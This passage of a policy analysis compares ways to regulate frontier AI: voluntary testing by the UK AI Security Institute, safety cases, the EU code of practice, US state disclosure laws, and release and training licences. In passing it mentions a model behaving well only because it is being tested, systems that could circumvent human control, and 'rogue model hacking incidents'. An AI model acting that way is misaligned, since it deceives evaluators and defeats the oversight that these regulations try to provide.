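In 2025, the government responded to calls for legal powers by pointing to existing regulators. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in July, Feryal Clark was asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. She replied for the government that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In October, Parallel Parliament recorded a similar reply from Baroness Lloyd of Effra to a question about giving the institute binding regulatory functions. A regulator at the point of use might, for example, oversee a hospital's use of an AI system, but it would not normally review the developer's decision to release the underlying model, which is the decision a safety case is meant to inform.

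The pressure grew in 2026. Westminster Brief reports that when an MP argued in May that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, the minister again cited rules at the point of use, along with new powers over unregulated chatbots. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group credited AISI with world-class technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action.

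The government then moved towards legal powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes broad government powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer anywhere in the world could fall within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

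Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models whose developers might release them late or not at all. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These cases predate the clause, so they indicate that Britain already gets some models late or not at all, but not how much the clause would add to the problem.

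The amendment did not settle AISI's own position. On 18 November, a month after the government tabled the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still described AISI as "not a regulator". The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the absence of safety evidence before release among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament. Even if the bill becomes law, it would create a power to inspect and test, which is different from a right to receive a safety case.

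## Submission to a regulator without prior approval

Buhl and colleagues describe two ways a government could make developers submit safety cases without requiring prior approval. In the weaker version, developers send a regulator a safety case when they release a model, and the regulator cannot block the release or punish the developer for it. In the stronger version, the law gives developers a general duty to manage the risks of their models, and the regulator uses the safety case to judge whether they have met it.

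### A duty to submit and nothing more

Buhl and colleagues present the weaker version as an extension of reporting rules that the United States already had. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to give the federal government the results of red-team tests and information about their training activities and who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The order initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

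Under that order, the government received facts. A safety case would also include the developer's argument that those facts showed the risk was acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expected regulators to learn from these arguments how the leading companies were keeping their models safe, which would help them write rules and standards for systems behind the frontier. For example, if several leading developers describe the same method of monitoring users and give good evidence that it works, the regulator can require that method when smaller companies reach the same level of capability a year or two later.

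Mandatory submission would also stop companies from withholding poor safety cases, as they can when sharing with AISI is voluntary. The regulator could compare every developer's case, for example to check whether one company had allowed for much less improvement after release than its competitors.

Buhl and colleagues saw the arrangement as a possible interim measure. The regulator would gain practice reviewing safety cases, and the government would add enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks. They did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. The interim period could end before anyone was hurt if the evidence came from the safety cases themselves, but not if governments waited for an accident.

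A duty to submit a safety case would also be hard to enforce without a penalty, because a developer could send two pages, or nothing. A workable version would need some sanction for failing to submit and for lying, even if it had none for releasing a dangerous model. An earlier paper on reporting considered this problem.

### Reporting facts or arguing for safety

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers regularly report safety information to governments, and share some of it with one another and with independent experts. They sorted the information into three categories:

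- Development and deployment, which includes a model's architecture, its training data and any training runs still to come. Only governments would receive this, because competitors could exploit it.
- Risks and harms, such as test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive this.
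- Mitigations, meaning the safeguards on the model and the company's internal procedures, with an account of any occasions when the procedures failed. These would go to the same three groups.

In cybersecurity, for example, a government would learn which cloud providers and data centres a developer used for training. Other developers and outside experts would not learn this, but they would hear if the model had discovered new software flaws or somebody had used it to break into a private network. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contributed information would receive any.

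Plain reporting is broader than a safety case and reaches more readers, but it does not require anyone to argue that the model is safe enough. A developer could fill in every category accurately and leave officials to work out whether the monitoring described under one heading made up for the hacking ability described under another. However, a regulator needs much less judgement to check that a report is complete than to assess a safety case. The two kinds of document would work well together, because an incident report could show that a claim in the safety case was false.

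Kolt and colleagues thought developers could start by reporting voluntarily, but they also described a legally required version, in which regulators could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and approved auditors could help detect it. They warned that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A safety case partly solves this problem, because a missing test leaves a gap in the argument. However, the gap matters only if the regulator can act on it, so under the weaker version a developer would lose nothing by avoiding an awkward test.

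Kolt and colleagues suggested encouraging candour by protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports, as some environmental and financial laws do. If lawmakers extended this protection to safety cases, the cases would lose one possible use, as evidence in a negligence suit.

Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before or after release, or whenever a model crosses some threshold. Timing matters even more for safety cases, because a regulator that receives one on the day of release can learn from it but has no time to point out a mistake before release.

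### One duty, written two ways

In the stronger version, the regulator can act against a developer that has managed its risks badly, so the law has to define good management. A duty to prevent models from helping people to carry out cyberattacks illustrates the choice. Written as specific rules, with invented numbers, it might require the developer to:

1. test the model on a named set of hacking exercises before release;
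2. withhold the model if it solves more than a fifth of the hardest ones;
3. train the model to refuse requests for malicious software, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer;
4. keep records of users' requests for 90 days, and have staff examine any that a filter flags.

The duty would be much shorter if it were written as an outcome. The developer would have to reduce to an acceptable level the risk that its model helps anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and submit a safety case explaining why it believes it has done so.

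An inspector could check compliance with the four rules fairly quickly, and the developer would know before release whether it had complied. But the rules would block some harmless releases and allow some dangerous ones. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws would fail the test, so the developer could not give it even to a few vetted security firms that wanted to repair those flaws. A model that did poorly on the exercises but was very good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords would pass.

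Under the outcome version, the developer of a weak model could make an inability argument like the one in AISI's template. The developer of a strong model could argue that only vetted firms had access, that staff monitored how those firms used the model, and that red-teamers had failed to bypass these restrictions. The regulator would have to decide whether the red team was skilled enough and whether the vetting would stop a determined impostor, and competent reviewers might disagree.

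The third rule could also become outdated. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, noted that developers had relied on this kind of training to make models refuse harmful requests, while newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be more effective. A rule that named the older method would keep companies using it until somebody amended the rule. As a compromise, they suggested a standard that sets a required level of resistance to jailbreaks and leaves the method to the developer.

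### Specific rules compared with safety cases

A regulator that writes the rules has to know which safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that regulators have less information, money and AI expertise than the companies they oversee, so it is more efficient to make the developer identify adequate safeguards and defend them. This also gives developers a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a company that has to follow a rule gains nothing by exceeding it. According to Schuett and colleagues, however, shared responsibility can leave gaps in accountability. After an accident, the company could say that the regulator had read its safety case and raised no objection.

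Rules are easier than safety cases for outsiders to scrutinise, and they can be applied more consistently. Anyone can see whether a regulator applies a rule equally to everyone, but the verdict on a safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement. Buhl and colleagues suggested an appeals process as a check on that judgement.

A regulator that sets rules spends more on writing and updating them, and less on enforcement, than one that relies on safety cases. Safety cases let a regulator begin sooner, but every model needs a separate expert review. Developers usually find it cheaper to prove that they have followed a rule than to make a safety case, and rules give them more legal certainty, although a badly written rule can force them to pay for precautions that do little good.

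Buhl and colleagues did not think either approach was clearly better at resisting manipulation. Companies can look for loopholes in rules. Schuett and colleagues gave the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. But a subjective review may sometimes let an inadequate safety case through. It is also unclear which approach better resists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of a rule than the review of a safety case. But a reviewer with wide discretion has more room to do favours, and a regulator that never has to work out what good practice is may come to depend on the industry for its knowledge.

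The choice therefore depends on the industry, and Buhl and colleagues listed the conditions under which safety cases are the better option:

- Experts do not know which precise actions would make the risk acceptable.
- Rules are slow and difficult to change.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The activity is risky enough to justify a higher cost.
- The law covers only a few developers.
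- Those developers can afford the expense and the legal uncertainty.

They thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI. They were less sure whether the number of developers would stay small, and less sure about the level of risk because experts disagreed about it. Overall, they concluded that the conditions favoured safety cases, with specific rules for well-understood risks. As frontier models advanced, regulators could turn the best practices they had found in safety cases into rules for later models with similar capabilities.

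A regulator without the power of prior approval can act only after a model is released. That may be tolerable when the company keeps the model on its own computers, since it can withdraw the model or add safeguards within hours. The limitation is serious when the company publishes the weights, because thousands of people may have copied them before the regulator finishes reading the safety case.

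### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues had given similar advice in July 2024, three months before the paper by Buhl and colleagues. Three of the five authors worked on both papers, so the agreement is unsurprising. Schuett and colleagues compared rules with principles, which set an aim and leave people to decide how to achieve it. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. In these terms, the duty to keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptable is a principle, and a safety case is one way for a developer to show that it has complied.

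*From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI* recommended that policymakers begin with principles, such as a requirement to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent organisations would closely monitor how developers complied. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each deployment, and regulators would be able to correct bad practices. Some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. Governments would also need to build up their expertise urgently. As good practices became established, more of the principles could become rules.

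Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices and thought that reporting requirements could already be quite specific rules instead of broad principles, because regulators knew roughly what information they needed and companies had commercial reasons to withhold some of it. They thought requirements for testing models and preventing misuse should stay broad. They placed security against theft in between, because national security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets but attacks specific to AI are new. A law could therefore specify when a developer must submit a safety case and what the case must contain, while leaving the developer to choose its safeguards.

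American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with detailed requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s. The requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and the industry found them burdensome. Schuett and colleagues explained that the first regulators knew more than the industry because nuclear technology came from the military. In AI, the companies know more than the regulators.

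They based their advice on seven assumptions:

1. The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
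7. Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If any of these assumptions is wrong, they wrote, an approach with more rules might be preferable. They named three situations in which it would be: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements, others such as academics can develop safety measures about as well as the companies can, or legal certainty is a main aim of the policy. The first two would directly contradict the second and third assumptions. The last could arise if the seventh assumption failed, for instance because the law had begun to cover small companies that lacked the resources to guess what a regulator would accept.

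The other assumptions differ in importance. If the first were false but the second true, policymakers would understand the danger but not the remedy, and would have little to put in a rule. If the fourth were false, the case for principles would be stronger, because companies that wanted what the public wanted would need less supervision. If the fourth is true, Schuett and colleagues were unsure which approach it favours, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the loopholes in a rule. If the fifth were false, better-informed regulators could write better rules, but they could also review safety cases more competently.

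The advice depends most on the sixth assumption. If regulators cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one, a principle allows developers to do more or less what they like. Schuett and colleagues thought that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the necessary expertise and could ask independent specialists for help with the rest. Later experience gives this view only limited support, because even METR's specialists had little way to check the facts in Anthropic's August 2026 report. A regulator could use legal powers to obtain the facts, but it would still need reviewers as capable as METR's.

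### The European Union's model report

The EU has come closest to requiring a safety case by law. Its AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they have complied. Two people behind the proposals of 2023 helped to lead the drafting, Yoshua Bengio as chair of one working group and Markus Anderljung as vice-chair of another. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but companies must meet the duties in the Act either way, and signing the code is not conclusive proof that they have.

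Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must include a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to go ahead.

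This is an argument, limited in scope, that the model is safe enough, so it is a safety case as Buhl and colleagues use the term. In its safety framework, the company must also define risk tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities and justify how its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues had asked for this kind of justification a year earlier.

The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the model. Once the model is released, the AI Act lets the Commission ask the company to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

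The code mixes rules and principles much as Schuett and colleagues had recommended. Its reporting rules are precise. Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and must reassess the framework at least once a year while the model is on the market. For safeguards against misuse, the code requires only "appropriate" measures and gives eight examples. For security, it lists particular protections but lets companies substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

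The public sees much less than the AI Office does. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, except for models that are about as safe as existing ones, or safer. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether the justifications are convincing, or whether the AI Office examines them carefully.

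### Frameworks and reports in three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it mainly requires developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

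The law does not require developers to argue that a model is safe enough. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new model they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Most of the information therefore goes directly to the public, but the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

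A developer can break this law by departing from its framework or making false statements about its risks, but not by writing a framework that accepts too much risk. Miotti and Wasil had complained that companies' promises were unenforceable. This law makes them enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. To comply with this law, Anthropic wrote the separate framework that Nathan Calvin criticised.

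New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to describe their approach to safety but not to prove that a particular model is safe enough. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

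Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two, but from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state required this when the governor signed the law in July 2026. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but the reviewer of a safety case would also have to judge whether the framework was adequate, and none of the three states requires a document showing that it is.

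The penalties differ more than the documents do. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to fall under the New York law. The European maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

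## Permission to release a model

Under a licensing system, a developer that has finished a model needs the regulator's permission before releasing it. If the regulator refuses, the company has paid for a product it cannot sell. A refusal can still prevent harm from a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because no outsider has a copy yet.

### The licence described in 2023

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a licence that a developer would need to release a frontier model widely. To get the licence, the developer would have to show that it complied with a set of safety standards, and it would keep the licence only while it continued to comply. They contrasted this with fines and public reprimands, which regulators impose only after a company has broken a rule. Financial supervisors already have similar powers. In the EU, for example, they can revoke a bank's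 authorisation.

The minimum standards would require a developer to:

- assess the model's risks thoroughly, with tests of its dangerous capabilities and of how well people can control it;
- let outside experts examine the model;
- follow a standard protocol that matches the form of release to the assessed risk, from unrestricted access, through release with safeguards, to no release at all;
- watch for new information after release, and repeat the assessment and update the safeguards if something significant emerges.

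Under the last standard, a developer that did nothing after users found a serious new capability in its model would no longer comply. It could lose its licence even if the model had passed every test before release.

Anderljung and colleagues compared the licence to the regulation of medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They did not ask for a safety case by name. Their licence requires developers to comply with the standards, but a developer could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model if the protocol was too lenient. A government could close this gap by making an adequate safety case one of the standards.

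They also proposed reserving licences for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They cited an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported pre-approval of certain AI systems by a regulator, and a later survey that put support at 70%, so the public may have been less cautious about licensing.

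A release licence has no effect on a model that is stolen before release or used only within the company, so Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences for development.

### The burden of proof

In the 2023 version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted safety standards to put the burden on companies to show that their plans kept risks below an acceptable level. The 2024 revision in *Science* expands this half-sentence into a paragraph headed "Safety cases".

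The paper gave two reasons for placing the burden on developers. Existing tests could easily miss problems, so clean results should not count as proof of safety. It was also unclear whether governments could quickly acquire the expertise to evaluate the models reliably.

Governments would set risk thresholds (the highest probability of a given harm they would accept), write down good practice, and employ experts and outside auditors to assess the safety cases. They would also run their own evaluations and hold developers liable for safety claims that proved false.

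The paper described the idea as politically workable even among people who disagreed about how powerful AI would become, because a weak system is easier to prove safe than a strong one. Someone who expected progress to stall could support the rule, since developers could then make a short inability argument every time. This is a good argument for agreeing on the principle, but the disagreement returns when a government sets the threshold. A sceptic would also object to paying for paperwork and waiting for a review whose result they considered certain.

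Their call for licences was much narrower and covered only exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could circumvent human control. Governments should also be ready to limit these systems' autonomy in key social roles, and to halt development or deployment in response to worrying capabilities, until adequate protections were in place. The safety case paragraph applies to frontier developers in general, but the government tasks it lists do not include a power to refuse release. A government that set thresholds and assessed safety cases would need only that power to run a release licence.

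### Why a model is harder to approve than a medicine

The comparison with medicines soon became common. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the most general models be "safe before sale", and the psychologist Gary Marcus recommended a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the US Senate. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had written a history of the FDA's control of medicines. His *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined what a similar regulator for AI would need.

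Carpenter defined approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator requires a company to test a product before selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. Companies test more under this system than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. Frontier AI developers, which also depend on a succession of new products, might respond in the same way.

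But the system works for medicines partly because a drug is easy to identify: it is a particular molecule, and every patient in a trial takes the same one. An AI model changes after release. Users can alter its behaviour with a little further training, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) pointed out in *An FDA for AI?* that scaffolding can change its risks without changing the model itself. The regulator has to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs separate approval. It may miss dangerous models if the definition is so broad that it has too many to examine, and dangerous models may escape review if the definition is too narrow. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law.

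A drug also has a defined use, and doctors have a good idea of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so regulators know to check for liver damage and can count cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below about one in 1,000. A model that refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a test gives much weaker assurance, because users will ask for things the testers did not think of, and some will deliberately search for a request that works.

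Carpenter illustrated the difficulty with a simple model from insurance. The total harm by time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of accidents so far and each Y is the cost of one accident. To use the formula, a regulator has to estimate how often accidents happen and how their costs vary. After decades of records, pharmacologists can do both for liver damage. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems taking over a power grid or releasing a biological weapon. The regulator may not even have a complete list of the possible disasters, and without one it cannot add up their probabilities.

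One reply is that tests of AI models need not resemble drug trials. Red-teaming is closer to a bank's stress test, in which supervisors ask whether the bank would survive an imagined crisis. Carpenter accepted that this comparison made the poor fit less serious, but knew of no financial regulator that required a stress test before a product's release. Stress tests can also miss crises that their designers do not imagine. Carpenter and Ezell noted that the tests before the 2008 financial crisis had not included a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a bank, an AI model might also behave well because it is being tested.

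For some diseases, the FDA approves drugs based on an early sign, such as tumour growth, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Carpenter suggested that successful jailbreaks might become a similar early sign that a model is dangerous. But researchers established the connection between tumour growth and survival, where it holds, by following patients who died, and a regulator would want to establish the connection between jailbreaks and catastrophes before any catastrophe happens.

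Safety cases are better at defining the product a regulator approves than at measuring its risk. A safety case has a stated scope, so the regulator would know what it had approved and when the approval lapsed. But if the objective is to keep the probability of a disaster below a set limit, someone still has to estimate that probability.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a different way to avoid defining the product. They argued that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. The government could then supervise a company as it supervises a bank, without deciding whether each modified model was new. But a safety case for a single model would fit less naturally into a company-wide licence.

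Carpenter and Ezell wrote that better tests and changes in the industry could remove some of the obstacles to approval, so nothing in their analysis "should be construed as an impossibility result".

### Delay, large companies and scarce experts

Even a regulator with good tests would take time to reach a decision. In May 2026, Castro accepted in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that concerns about AI models' hacking ability were legitimate, but called government approval the wrong response. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the article, preferred more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models in voluntary partnership with developers.

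According to Carpenter, the main cost of approval in medicine comes from the experiments beforehand, not from the regulator's decision. In AI, waiting for the decision could be a larger share of the cost, because frontier developers already run many of the tests and a test of a model can take days, while a clinical trial takes years. A three-month review would matter a good deal to a company that expected a competitor to overtake its model within six months. It would also delay legitimate uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

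Licences may also strengthen the companies that already lead the industry. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assessed the feasibility of licensing and three other kinds of regulation, and warned that some proposals could favour powerful incumbents, reduce competition and concentrate the benefits of AI. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger and wanted governments to actively counteract it. But Carpenter thought approval was more feasible in an industry with few producers, because a regulator can watch a handful of large companies and they can afford to comply. A high threshold for licensing reduces this conflict between competition and feasibility by exempting small developers, at least until cheaper training methods let them build dangerous models too.

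Guha and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which they called regulatory mismatch. If a terrorist's main obstacle is getting materials or a laboratory, and the information is already on the internet, a licence for language models will cost a lot and do little to prevent an attack. The strength of this objection depends on what the models can do. It was reasonable for biological weapons in 2023, but it is weaker for cyberattacks now that models can find and exploit software flaws themselves. Guha and colleagues also doubted that a regulator could easily define safety standards without knowing how people would use a model.

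The regulator would also need many experts. Carpenter and Ezell observed that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and that nothing similar existed for AI. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a lack of expertise makes regulatory capture more likely. Their suggested precautions included rotating officials between posts, making them wait before taking jobs in the industry, and consulting independent experts. Bengio and colleagues offered safety cases partly as an answer to this shortage, but they would not fully solve it. A developer can gather most of the evidence, but to refuse permission, an official has to understand the argument well enough to explain what is wrong with it.

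Enforcement is another difficulty. A regulator cannot refuse permission for a model it does not know about. Carpenter and Ezell thought large training runs might be detectable because the companies that supply the computing power could notice such heavy use. Conditions that last beyond approval may be harder to enforce. Drug companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies for medicines approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. AI developers could likewise neglect the monitoring their licence required after release, unless the regulator was willing to revoke it.

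Carpenter's main reply was that governments could experiment. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove medicines from the market, a 1938 law added review before sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. A government could start by registering AI models and learn from the results. It could also abandon an approval system for AI more easily than one for medicines, because professions and companies have not yet grown up around AI approval as they have around drug approval. Carpenter acknowledged that the most severe disasters might leave no chance to learn from them. Bullock and Christoph Winter (2026) similarly recommended that governments avoid over-regulation for now and build their capacity to act later, rather than restrict frontier models until developers could prove them safe.

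### A Senate bill with a 90-day review

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the US Congress on 19 December 2024, would have given the government a veto over releases. It covered a model if all of these conditions held:

- the developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials, or cyber operations;
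- users in the United States could gain access to it.

A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would have designed a standard evaluation of how much a model added to what a person could do without it. Before deployment, the developer would have had to run the evaluation, notify the office and submit the findings. The head of the office could then have started a review, with 90 days to complete it. If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the office could have prohibited the release.

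The developer was entitled to an explanation. It could submit new material for another review, again within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

Although the penalties were severe, the burden of proof stayed largely with the government. The office did not have to review every model, and the ban applied only to models it had prohibited, so a developer did not need approval to release one. The developer also did not have to write a safety case. The office would score the test results against a standard rubric, although it could ask for additional material. The bill left the timetable for notification to later regulations.

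The bill also excluded some of the risks that concerned Bengio and colleagues. The office could not require the evaluation to cover anything beyond the listed risks, so a model's tendency to evade human control would count only if it led to one of them. The bill treated deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it did not cover internal use.

To address the shortage of expertise, the bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and required other agencies to lend it staff. The office would have had a budget of $50 million. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

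### Voluntary review and the proposals of 2026

The idea returned in 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April, the company limited its release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed some federal officials and helped persuade the White House to support safety measures it had resisted. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary based on Politico's reporting, a draft order in May included a voluntary 90-day review. The White House withdrew the draft after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider.

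President Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the head of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers who give the government access do not have to argue that the model is safe.

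The voluntary system may have been less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down. Fable did not return until weeks later, after private negotiations and with new restrictions. Cato called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

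Cato opposes approval rules in general, so it had reason to present the episode as unfavorably as possible. Still, its comparison with formal licensing is useful. A licensing law would normally set out the grounds for refusal and give the company a way to appeal, as the 2024 bill did. By Cato's account, Anthropic had no public standard to meet and no way to challenge the decision. A company that submitted a safety case under these conditions could not know which claim it had to prove.

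Members of Congress meanwhile worked on more formal powers. A bipartisan House bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but developers would not need permission to release one (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators considered something closer to a licence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws.

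Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This brings the plan close to a safety case, but developers would have to provide proof only on request, and they would have to show that their precautions were reasonable, not that the remaining risk was acceptable. The report relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, who described talks still under way.

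In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, pressed the Senate to go further. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. They also asked Congress to let states keep their own stronger laws. The letter does not mention licences or safety cases, but its demands resemble the standards that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to enforce through licensing.

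As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals, and American developers could still release a frontier model without federal approval. Britain did not require approval either, nor did the European Union, where a company must send the AI Office its justification but does not have to wait for an answer. China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice they do before launch. That review deals largely with the content a service may produce, including on politics, and does not require a safety case about catastrophic risk.

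## Permission to train a model

Some proposals required a developer to get permission before training began, because a release licence cannot stop somebody from stealing an unreleased model, or stop the model from doing damage inside the company, perhaps before training has finished.

Wasil and colleagues thought that a developer might have to prove it could protect its weights. They pointed to Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company promised not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security met a set standard. Criminals had to be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and even a state could not be able to steal them without significant expense. A promise like this has to take effect before training, because improving security later does not help if the weights have already been stolen.

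Harm from an unreleased model seemed more speculative in 2024 than it does now. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress cited "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" among the risks that Congress needed to address, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A check at release cannot prevent any such incident that occurs inside a developer's laboratory before then.

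An early refusal also costs the company less, because the company has not yet paid for the training, although it may already have bought the hardware. The company therefore has less reason to fight the decision.

### Judging a model that does not exist

Before training, nobody can test the model, attack it or look inside it. The developer can offer results from earlier models, a forecast of the new one's capabilities, and a plan in case the forecast is wrong.

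Results from earlier models are most useful when the new model is only slightly better, but a developer usually pays for a large training run because it hopes the new model will do things the last one could not. Forecasts can easily be wrong, which weakens the inability argument in particular, because a developer cannot show that a model fails a set of dangerous tasks until the model has been trained.

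A regulator can examine the plan in full, but it works only if staff notice a problem and are willing to stop an expensive training run.

Nuclear regulators also decide before construction starts, but they can study the reactor's design. A training plan is a poor substitute for a design because it describes how the developer will make the model but not what the model will be able to do. To reduce this problem, the regulator could allow training to begin, require tests of the partly trained model at intervals, and keep the power to stop the run.

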